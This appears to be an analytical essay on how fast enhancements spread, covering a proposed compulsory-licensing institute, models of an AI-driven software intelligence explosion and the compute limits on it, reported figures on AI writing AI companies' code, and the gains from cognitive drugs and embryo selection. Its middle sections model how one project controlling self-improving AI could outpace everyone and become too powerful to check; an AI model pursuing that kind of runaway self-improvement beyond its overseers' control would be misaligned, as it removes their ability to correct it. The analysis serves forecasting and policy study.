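Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, argued that governments should not simply wait for useful technologies to spread, and that slow diffusion may itself be an injustice. Because philosophers disagree about which inequalities are unjust, they started from a harm that most theories of justice condemn rather than from a complete theory: undeserved and unchosen deprivation of necessities such as food, safe water and protection from serious preventable disease. This deprivation continues while people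 wait for an innovation that could relieve it.

They added two harms that can affect people who are not poor. One is domination, in which early access to a technology gives some people an unacceptable advantage in political power. The other is exclusion, which could arise if enhancements of thinking and communication let their users cooperate economically in a new and very productive way. People without the enhancements might be unable to take part, or able to do so only poorly, and would in effect be "the newly disabled". They thought this exclusion would also be a matter of justice, since American law requires reasonable accommodation for people with disabilities.

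The two dangers can arise at different times. Domination is most likely early on, when few people have the technology. In the cooperation example, most people already have the enhancement. An employer can easily ignore a skill that 1% of workers have, but may well redesign every job around one that 95% have. Wider adoption could therefore make life worse for the last people to get the enhancement, even if the average lag is short.

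Buchanan and colleagues did not think innovation always favours people already ahead. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic, mobile phones help poor people coordinate their work and politics, and online medical information narrows the knowledge gap between patients and doctors. They noted that some cognitive enhancement drugs work best for people of lower ability, so universal use would narrow differences. They also described literacy as an extremely valuable cognitive enhancement that governments and charities already work to spread.

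The paper's examples and its account of the obstacles suggest a general theory of why useful innovations spread, though it does not state one. Many innovations cost little to supply to one more person. Where competitors can sell them, the price can fall towards that cost, and public programmes can reach people who still cannot pay. The authors blamed much of the slow spread on patents, which let the holder charge a monopoly price. They acknowledged that other innovations spread slowly because they are not very valuable.

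They saw little hope in banning innovations that might increase inequality. Nobody can reliably predict an innovation's effects, and research forbidden in one country tends to move to another, as happened with gene therapy and embryonic stem cells. They proposed that countries create a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation by treaty. It would award prizes for useful innovations, but its main power would be to authorise compulsory licences, which let other firms make a patented product without the patent holder's consent.

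The process would have several stages:

1. The institute puts a slowly spreading innovation on a watchlist and privately notifies its producer.
2. If access does not improve, it issues a public warning.
3. It proposes a licence for a particular country and a limited period, perhaps one to ten years, and invites comments.
4. An assembly votes on the proposal. In one suggested design, industrialised countries, developing countries, charities and similar organisations, and innovating firms each have eight of the 32 seats.
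5. The producer gets another chance to improve access before the country decides whether to use the authorisation.

Immediate action would require a supermajority of the assembly and majorities in three of its four groups, so developing countries and charities could not impose a licence by themselves, nor could large drug companies veto one. The institute would pay the patent holder fair compensation from its own funds, so that royalties would not push the price back up. The authors expected that the threat of a licence would usually be enough to lower prices, because producers could keep their patents by doing so.

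They preferred this to a scheme by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, under which drug developers could choose to give up ordinary patent rights in return for public rewards based on how much disease their drugs prevented. They thought the prospect of losing a monopoly would be a more effective incentive, though they conceded that drug companies would be hard to win over to their own institute. Under Pogge's scheme, companies might not trust governments to keep paying for decades. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly called on rich countries to try to raise development aid to 0.7% of national product. By 2007 only five small European countries had exceeded that target.

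In the simple model of the lead, cheaper licensed copies would shorten the adoption lag. The paper acknowledges that lower expected profits might also discourage research, which would lengthen the research cycle. Both effects would reduce the lead, but slower research would do so by leaving everyone with fewer enhancements.

The institute would help least where patents are not the main obstacle. A licence to make an implant does not provide trained surgeons, and an inventor who keeps a method secret instead of patenting it has no patent to license. The procedure would also take time, with a comment period of perhaps 45 or 60 days and an assembly that meets once a year. That would be quick enough for a drug that takes ten years to reach poor countries, but too slow if a new version came out every few months, because a licence for one version might arrive after its first users had moved on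 to the next.

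## The case that software escapes the physical cycles

The compounding described in the previous section requires research cycles to keep getting shorter. Trials limit how short they can get for a drug or an implant, but several writers think AI largely avoids this limit. If they are right and AI systems come to do AI research, the people who control the best system could get several new versions in the time everyone else takes to get one.

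### Rewriting a brain and rewriting a file

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, compared improving a brain with improving a program. To make a brain more intelligent, people have to discover which change would help, such as denser connections between neurons, and then invent a physical way to make that change in living tissue. An AI improving a program needs only the discovery, because making the change is then, in Cortese's words, "as easy as rewriting words on a file".

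He also thought people would choose to go more slowly, because someone whose brain changed too much at once might lose the sense of being the same person. That risk would not necessarily deter an AI, which has not evolved a fear of death.

The comparison makes software look slightly easier to improve than it is. A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers. Rewriting the file that holds them takes seconds, but nobody knows in advance which numbers would be better, so a computer has to find them through training. For the most powerful systems, the main phase of training can occupy large data centres for several months, according to Forethought.

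Cortese believed the danger lay in any agent becoming far more intelligent than the others. He therefore proposed that a self-improving AI treat the enhancement of humans as part of its own improvement:

1. The AI raises its own intelligence by one increment.
2. It devises a test, comparable to the Turing test, of whether humans are about as intelligent as it is.
3. It finds a way to enhance human brains until people pass the test, perhaps with biotechnology or nanotechnology.
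4. It begins the next increment.

Requiring an AI to wait until everyone had the matching enhancement before improving itself again would deliberately restore the slow cycles. If the AI could improve itself in a month, but developing the enhancement and getting it to everyone took ten years, each increment would take ten years and one month. The AI would never be more than one increment ahead.

Developers would have a strong incentive to cheat. In this example, a developer who dropped the rule could complete about 120 increments while a compliant rival completed one. Cortese saw a similar weakness in international treaties, because whoever built a self-improving AI might become too powerful to punish. The rule would also have to survive every rewrite of the AI, yet Cortese offered it as a way to avoid designing goals that stay fixed as an AI modifies itself.

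He described gradual uploading as another way around the asymmetry. Surgeons or machines would replace a brain with a computer simulation one component at a time, and the person could then edit their mind as an AI edits its own. But uploading is itself an enhancement that somebody has to research, manufacture and distribute. The first people to upload would move to the fast cycle while everyone else waited for the operation.

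### One project or a whole economy

Fast software research opens a gap only if the improvements stay with the people who made them. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both accepted that growth could be very fast, but they disagreed about whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that improved its own design would also get better at making further improvements. People had improved their tools, institutions and knowledge, but always with the same basic design of brain. He thought a project with the right insights might go from unremarkable to far ahead of everyone in weeks or hours. He also doubted that rivals could share much along the way, because a component written for one design of mind might be useless in another.

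Hanson expected progress to come from many modest improvements, too many for any one project to make. He imagined a company called UberTool that would build a set of tools, use them to improve one another and keep them to itself. He argued that tools across the economy already improve one another, and that a firm that cuts itself off gives up everyone else's improvements. He considered Douglas Engelbart's laboratory as a real example. The team there, which developed the computer mouse, hoped that better tools for thinking would help it make still better ones. Its ideas eventually spread throughout the computer industry, but the laboratory did not outgrow its competitors.

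Suppose an AI system has 100 kinds of component, and 100 equally productive firms each improve a different one every year. If the firms trade, every firm's system gets 100 improvements a year. A firm that refuses to trade gets only one, and would have to become 100 times as productive to keep up.

That is hopeless for a firm with human staff, but perhaps not for one with automated researchers. Forethought estimates that by the time AI can do all AI research, the computing power used to train such a system could run enough copies to match the output of millions of top researchers. Sandberg had guessed that a group needs at least the population of a small nation to keep developing technology indefinitely, and a single company might then have that many minds.

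Automation could also close one of the routes by which knowledge leaks. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that human researchers sometimes leave to start competitors, but AI models presumably would not. However, Yudkowsky's worry about incompatible parts has not matched recent practice well. Competing developers build on the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement that one of them publishes is often useful to the rest, though they could choose to stop publishing.

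### Can software research accelerate on fixed hardware?

In the Forethought report of March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. They defined software as everything except hardware, including training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Because the stock of chips is fixed, chip factories cannot slow or speed up the process in their scenario.

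In their simplest version, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six papers and then 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only three papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, an endless series of doublings would take eight months in total. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

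The general version has one main variable, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the number of AI researchers has doubled in the meantime,

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling again takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even though progress slows in this second case, software becomes 32 times better in 300 days. The condition that r be greater than 1 is a version of Hanson's point about the self-improving engineer, with r measuring how quickly the task gets harder.

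This approach lets researchers estimate r before any AI does the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
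| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They put the most weight on image recognition, where the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. They advised particular caution about the figure for algorithms in general, which comes from comparing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

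These figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training, so Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, which the AI researchers in the model would not have. The final range includes both outcomes, and they considered an acceleration "at least decently likely" but could not be confident either way.

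### How much progress in how little time

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, tries to estimate the size of the acceleration. Its scenario starts on the day a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power again stays fixed, and no one stops the work for safety checks or legal advice. The result depends on four variables.

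| Variable | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software research | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, the returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p, the benefit of more researchers working in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The variable p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. It is well below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share computers. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so progress still accelerates if and only if r exceeds 1. In this model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

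Davidson and Houlden reached their median r of 1.2 by starting from 1.4 for image recognition and doubling it, because more efficient training also allows more capable models. Improvements after training raised it to about 4. They reduced this to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware, and then to 1.2 because they expected returns to worsen by 2030. Each step involved a good deal of judgement. If improvements after training added nothing, the same calculation would give about 0.8, and progress would slow down.

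They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. About 60% of runs produced more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about 20% produced more than ten years of progress in that time. A "year of progress" means the amount that software and computing power together have recently produced in a year.

The feedback loop adds little to the 60%. At the median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Even without feedback, an initial speed-up drawn from their range is at least sixfold about 60% of the time. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. In the model, the chance of three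 years' progress within four months is about 40%, but the initial speed-up alone would be large enough only about 20% of the time.

The initial speed-up is therefore crucial, and estimates of it rest partly on opinion. Five AI researchers' estimates of how much such a system would accelerate overall progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up of software research. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8-fold to be cautious, and wrote that they did not put much faith in the specific numbers.

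### If the cycle has a minimum length

Both models treat improvement as continuous. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead treats it as a series of separate rounds in which each AI produces a better successor. The length of a round, called the generation time, corresponds to the research cycle T in the simple model of the lead. The paper is purely mathematical and contains no new measurements.

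Ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if an endless series of rounds of improvement takes a finite time in total and the gains add up without limit. Rounds lasting 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/4 of a month and so on take two months altogether. Rounds lasting 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total time is infinite. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, even a minute, only a limited number fit into any period, so ability stays finite however much each round adds.

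According to the paper, such a minimum is very likely. Redesigning the tools around a model can take seconds, developing a better training method takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. The fastest of these loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their benefits would soon run out if nothing else changed. The paper suggests that growth might speed up while AI takes over the research, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off.

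However, a minimum cycle time does not guarantee small leads. If each round takes a month and doubles ability, a group six months behind has 1/64 of the leaders' ability. If the gain per round also grows, the group falls further behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* itself points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would be enough to fit a decade of progress into each year.

The paper also warns that early growth figures, measured over a limited period, cannot show whether AI is on a path to infinite ability in a finite time. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern would never reach that point.

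### Experiments, training runs and the limits of parallel work

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took only 10%. If a company suddenly had 900 times as much intellectual labour but the same number of chips, its researchers would have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

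Some evidence suggests that limited computing power would slow AI research less than expected. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers estimated that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If they are right, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would do about six times as much work, provided they did not duplicate one another's efforts. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

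But small experiments may miss the most valuable improvements. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research suggesting that recent methods raised the efficiency of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, researchers will eventually lack the computing power to use better ideas. In an extreme illustration in the paper's appendix, better algorithms improve AI only up to a level set by the available computing power, and further progress requires more chips.

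Training time is a separate constraint, since even a better AI researcher has to wait for its successor to be trained. Eth and Davidson answer that researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. When Davidson and Houlden included retraining in a variant of their model, their broad conclusions held. Eth and Davidson's reply works as long as training can keep getting shorter, which a minimum generation time would prevent.

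Trammell raises a different problem, which is that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. In his example, a robot factory's productivity will not double within ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds.

Standard models include some loss from working in parallel, but they set no ceiling. With Davidson and Houlden's median value of p, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about eight times as fast, and a billion times as many make it about 500 times as fast. Trammell argues that at any given time there is a number beyond which extra researchers are useless. He attributes this to two features of AI research:

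- Experiments consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each one.
- Researchers have to share out the work, learn from one another's results and combine them.

Better tools can raise the ceiling, and the outcome depends on how fast they raise it. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard models remain correct. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

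Trammell thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since copies can share code and experimental records without years of education. The ceiling could therefore jump when AI takes over research. Hardly anyone has studied how fast it would rise afterwards. He proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

He treats similarity among AI researchers as a separate limitation. Today, copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that further investment in training will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

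Trammell's point about experiments resembles More's, but a trial of a brain implant may have to run for years, while an AI experiment may finish in hours and a full training run in months. Software research may well have a minimum cycle, but it is likely to be much shorter than the cycle for anything that goes into a human body.

### How much AI research AI was doing by September 2026

AI companies have published more and more figures on their use of AI in research. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter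 of 2026.

Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was as good or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run internal coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026) on his software blog.

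This evidence shows that AI use has grown very quickly, but not that research has sped up nearly as much. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and people still have to check the code. The Decoder reports that human review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Estimates of the effect on productivity are lower and less reliable. Anthropic's staff put it at about fourfold in a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey for this reason. The review also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could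 greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

AI has done less well in tests where it works without help. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested whether agents could do more, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR roughly estimates that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that was already highly optimised, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions.

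Anthropic's own assessment, published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. That rules out the more dramatic scenarios for the period it covers, but the test would not detect smaller changes, such as a lasting increase of 50%.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to answer this the same month. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without adding human researchers or computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

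They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so a doubling of effort goes with a doubling of efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15% or more.

To see how close AI has come to the threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clear effect on productivity and used the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff as a generous figure for recent models. On those assumptions, productivity rose about 9% per point, well short of the threshold. Reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

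Different estimates could easily change this result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms have recently become ten times as efficient each year, when every stage of training is included. If research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the reported gain would exceed it. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point. They also believe the effect of each point is increasing, so a calculation based on the past two years may understate the strength of the loop today.

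In a note about the paper, two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discussed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would become three times as fast by 2029.

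An acceleration might also affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. Even there, progress may come in spurts. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI cannot improve, eliminating the other half only doubles efficiency. People with early access to the resulting AI could get far ahead in software or computational chemistry but gain little in work that depends on judgement and has no quick test of success.

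## How long human enhancements take to develop and how much each adds

Changes to the human body take longer than changes to software, and how much longer depends on the method. A student can take a new drug today and a better one next year, but a person born from a selected embryo needs about two decades to grow up and keeps the same genes for life. The methods also differ in how much one version adds. Some add a few points on a test, while the larger gains so far exist only in calculations.

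### Drugs

Healthy people who take drugs to think better mostly use modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, or the stimulants methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo. The participants were healthy, not short of sleep and mostly in their twenties. In most studies, they took cognitive tests 90 to 150 minutes after a dose.

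The effect size in the table is the difference between the average scores on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Abilities with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating of memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
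| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None found | None |

An effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.12 would move them to the 55th. If the tests had been IQ tests, which have a standard deviation of 15, the gains would be about three and two points.

These estimates could be too low. In PsyPost's article *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), researchers who had reviewed the modafinil trials argued that many of the tests were too easy. Healthy people do very well on them without a drug, which leaves little room for improvement. Roberts and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using results from the hardest version of a task when a study reported several. They also used only the highest dose in each study, although the best dose may differ between abilities.

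The estimates could also be too high, because 22 papers did not report the necessary figures and their data were not available on request. Earlier results vary widely. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of several kinds of enhancement, cites a meta-analysis that found an effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate, but concludes that drugs work no better than computer training, exercise and sleep. If so, people without access to the drugs could get a similar benefit from these alternatives.

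Most of this evidence concerns single doses. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) also covered single doses, in 19 placebo-controlled trials. A lasting lead would require a benefit that persists through months of use, which single-dose trials cannot show.

New versions also arrive slowly, since a drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from discovery to approval. American regulators approved methylphenidate in 1955 and modafinil in 1998, but modafinil did no better in the pooled trials. Nobody developed either drug mainly to enhance healthy people, so a company with that aim might do better. But Roberts and colleagues note that exactly how these drugs improve thinking is unknown, which makes it hard to design a stronger successor or predict whether the effects of two drugs would add up.

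The law limits access more than manufacturing does. All three drugs are legally controlled, yet in surveys in the United States and Europe, between 5% and 55% of respondents had used such drugs at some time, depending on which drugs the survey counted. If a pill gave someone a large advantage, other people would start taking it within months.

### Choosing among embryos

A clinic compares embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by reading their DNA and calculating a polygenic score for each. The score adds up the estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants that each affect intelligence slightly.

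The average gain depends on how many embryos the parents have and how accurate the score is:

gain = σ × r × m(n) / √2

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and the trait. The term m(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula divides by √2 because embryos with the same parents differ less than unrelated people do.

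Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) applied this reasoning to a future with accurate scores. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, it assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. Choosing the best of ten would then add 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. In the formula, a standard deviation of 7.5 points corresponds to a score that explains half of all the variation in IQ.

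Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, used a genetic score available at the time that explained 4.3% of the variation in intelligence. They simulated 500 couples by randomly pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men, then generated ten or fifty virtual children for each couple. Selecting among ten embryos would raise IQ by about 3 points on average, and selecting among five, the typical yield of one round of IVF, would raise it by 2.5.

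The two papers therefore agree closely on the mathematics. If Shulman and Bostrom had used a score that explained 4.3%, their figure for ten embryos would have been about 3.4 points.

Adding more embryos helps less than improving the genetic scores used to choose among them. Karavani and colleagues estimated that 1,000 embryos would give 1.7 times the gain from ten, using a simplified formula in which the gain rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. An exact calculation gives about 2.1 times. A score that explained four times as much of the variation would double the gain from any number of embryos.

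One family's gain may also differ widely from the average. With the 2019 score, the 95% prediction interval for a selected child's IQ extends about 29 points either side of the expected value. Even if a score captured everything that genes contribute, the interval would extend 13 to 19 points either side. Karavani and colleagues tested the method on real families with an average of ten grown children, using a score for height that is much better than the one for IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

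### Better scores and the first commercial services

Polygenic scores for intelligence have improved since 2019. Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, claims that its score explains 16% of the variation in general cognitive ability among participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Kirkegaard, an enthusiast for the technology, reports the claim in *A new polygenic score for intelligence*.

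A genetic score's accuracy among unrelated people may not hold among siblings. Some variants predict high test scores only because they are common in families that provide a good environment, and all the embryos of one couple would grow up in the same family. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an overview of the companies, explains that developers need to check whether a score predicts differences between siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports such a test of a new score in two groups of siblings. The score is used in a commercial product, and its developers have not fully disclosed how they built it, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole procedure.

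*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a sceptic of the industry, assumes that the genetic differences a score could detect within families explain 14% of the variation in IQ, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points. The table applies the formula to these figures and to 80%, the highest estimate of the heritability of IQ that Karavani and colleagues considered.

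| Share of variation that the score explains | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (score used in 2019) | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 14% (sceptic's limit within families) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 16% (company's figure, if it holds among siblings) | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 80% (all genetic influence, on a high estimate) | 11.0 | 14.6 | 23.8 |

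Sceptics and sellers disagree less about current gains than their rhetoric suggests. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum post in favour of genetic enhancement, estimates that a service sold by the company Heliospect adds 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mainly on the number of embryos. They disagree more about future gains. If the sceptic's figure of 14% is right, today's methods are already near their limit, but the gain from five embryos could still double if the larger estimates of heritability are right.

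A small rise in a group's average IQ has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes. If the average rises by 6 points and the spread stays the same, the share with an IQ above 145 more than triples, from roughly 1 in 740 to 1 in 215. A group of early users could therefore produce more than its share of outstanding scientists, even though most of its members would be hard to tell from other people.

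The gain is smaller if the best of five embryos does not lead to a birth and the parents have to use the second best. With a score that explains 14%, the expected gain then falls from 4.6 points to about 2. Most parents also care about more than one trait. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group that did the 2019 study, points out that choosing for several traits reduces the gain in each, and that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism.

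Rich parents can gain more from embryo selection by paying for more rounds of IVF, but not much more. A couple who got 20 embryos from four rounds would gain only about 1.6 times as much as a couple with five.

### Who can use embryo selection

To have embryos screened, a couple must go through IVF, which is expensive, uncomfortable and somewhat risky for the mother. The law can also limit screening. Carmi Lab describes it as legal in the United States, but Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported in 2019 that British law allowed it only to prevent serious disease.

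Doctors are mostly unconvinced by polygenic embryo screening. Fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that differences between embryos were usually modest. It also notes that nobody has fully tested such scores at the embryo level.

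Companies sell these services despite this caution. Live Science (2026) reported that the industry has no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and that companies face few consequences for misleading advertising. Weak regulation shortens the research cycle, because a company can sell a new score as soon as it has calculated one, but early buyers may get a smaller lead than they paid for.

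Genetic scores for IQ and height work considerably worse in people without European ancestry, because most of the research has used European participants. Two couples could therefore pay the same price for the same service and get quite different gains. Lower prices and more clinics would not close that gap, which would require new genetic studies.

### The wait for children to grow up

Embryo selection has two separate cycles. A new polygenic score can come out every year, but the children selected with it cannot do research for at least two decades.

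The first, the time between versions, is short because researchers can test a score on siblings who are already adults. If the company's 16% holds within families, the gain from five embryos rose from about 2.6 to 4.9 points between 2019 and 2025, or by about 0.4 points a year. Researchers made that progress without help from selected children.

The second is the time before enhanced people can improve the method themselves. An exceptional child might contribute at 15, but most scientists start research in their twenties. Counting pregnancy and training, each round of improvement takes about 25 years, so three would take 75. The compounding described earlier could hardly begin within one career.

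The effect on the whole workforce would be slower still. Suppose that a tenth of parents started using embryo selection this year and that everyone worked from 25 to 65. After 40 years, a tenth of workers aged 25 to 40 would have come from selected embryos, and no older workers would have, so they would make up less than 4% of the workforce. If each had gained 5 points, the workforce's average would have risen by about 0.2 points. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expected embryo selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

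Growing up postpones the first families' lead by about two decades, during which governments and other families can react, but does not remove it.

Caution could lengthen the adoption lag. Many parents would want to see how the first children turned out, and intelligence is hard to test in babies. If these parents waited until those children were eight, they would adopt the service at least eight years late, even if it were free and available at every clinic.

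### Several generations in a laboratory

The genetic part of the process could become much faster if parents did not have to be people. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a proposal to run several rounds of selection before any child is born. Carl Shulman first described its current form in 2009. It has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
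3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the scores have risen as far as desired.

Shulman and Bostrom supposed that eggs and sperm derived from stem cells could mature in six months or less. Under their assumption about how accurately genes can predict intelligence, each round of choosing one embryo in ten would add at most 11.5 IQ points, so five rounds would add at most about 57 points in two and a half years. With a genetic score that explains 14% of the variation in intelligence, five rounds would add about 30.

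Repeated selection can add more than a single selection because each new generation shuffles the genes again. Twelve rounds of choosing one embryo in ten are as selective as choosing one in a trillion. Under Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, a single choice from a trillion embryos would add only a little over 50 IQ points, because all the embryos would have the same two parents. Twelve rounds with many donors could in theory add more than twice as much.

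The real figures would probably be lower. Selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and scores become less reliable as chromosomes recombine. The scores are also based on people with ordinary combinations of variants. Comparing adult siblings can show whether a score works within that range, but nobody alive has a combination far outside it. Developers would have to produce a child and wait, and a serious defect might appear only at school age or later, so this method would take the longest to test properly even though its rounds are the fastest.

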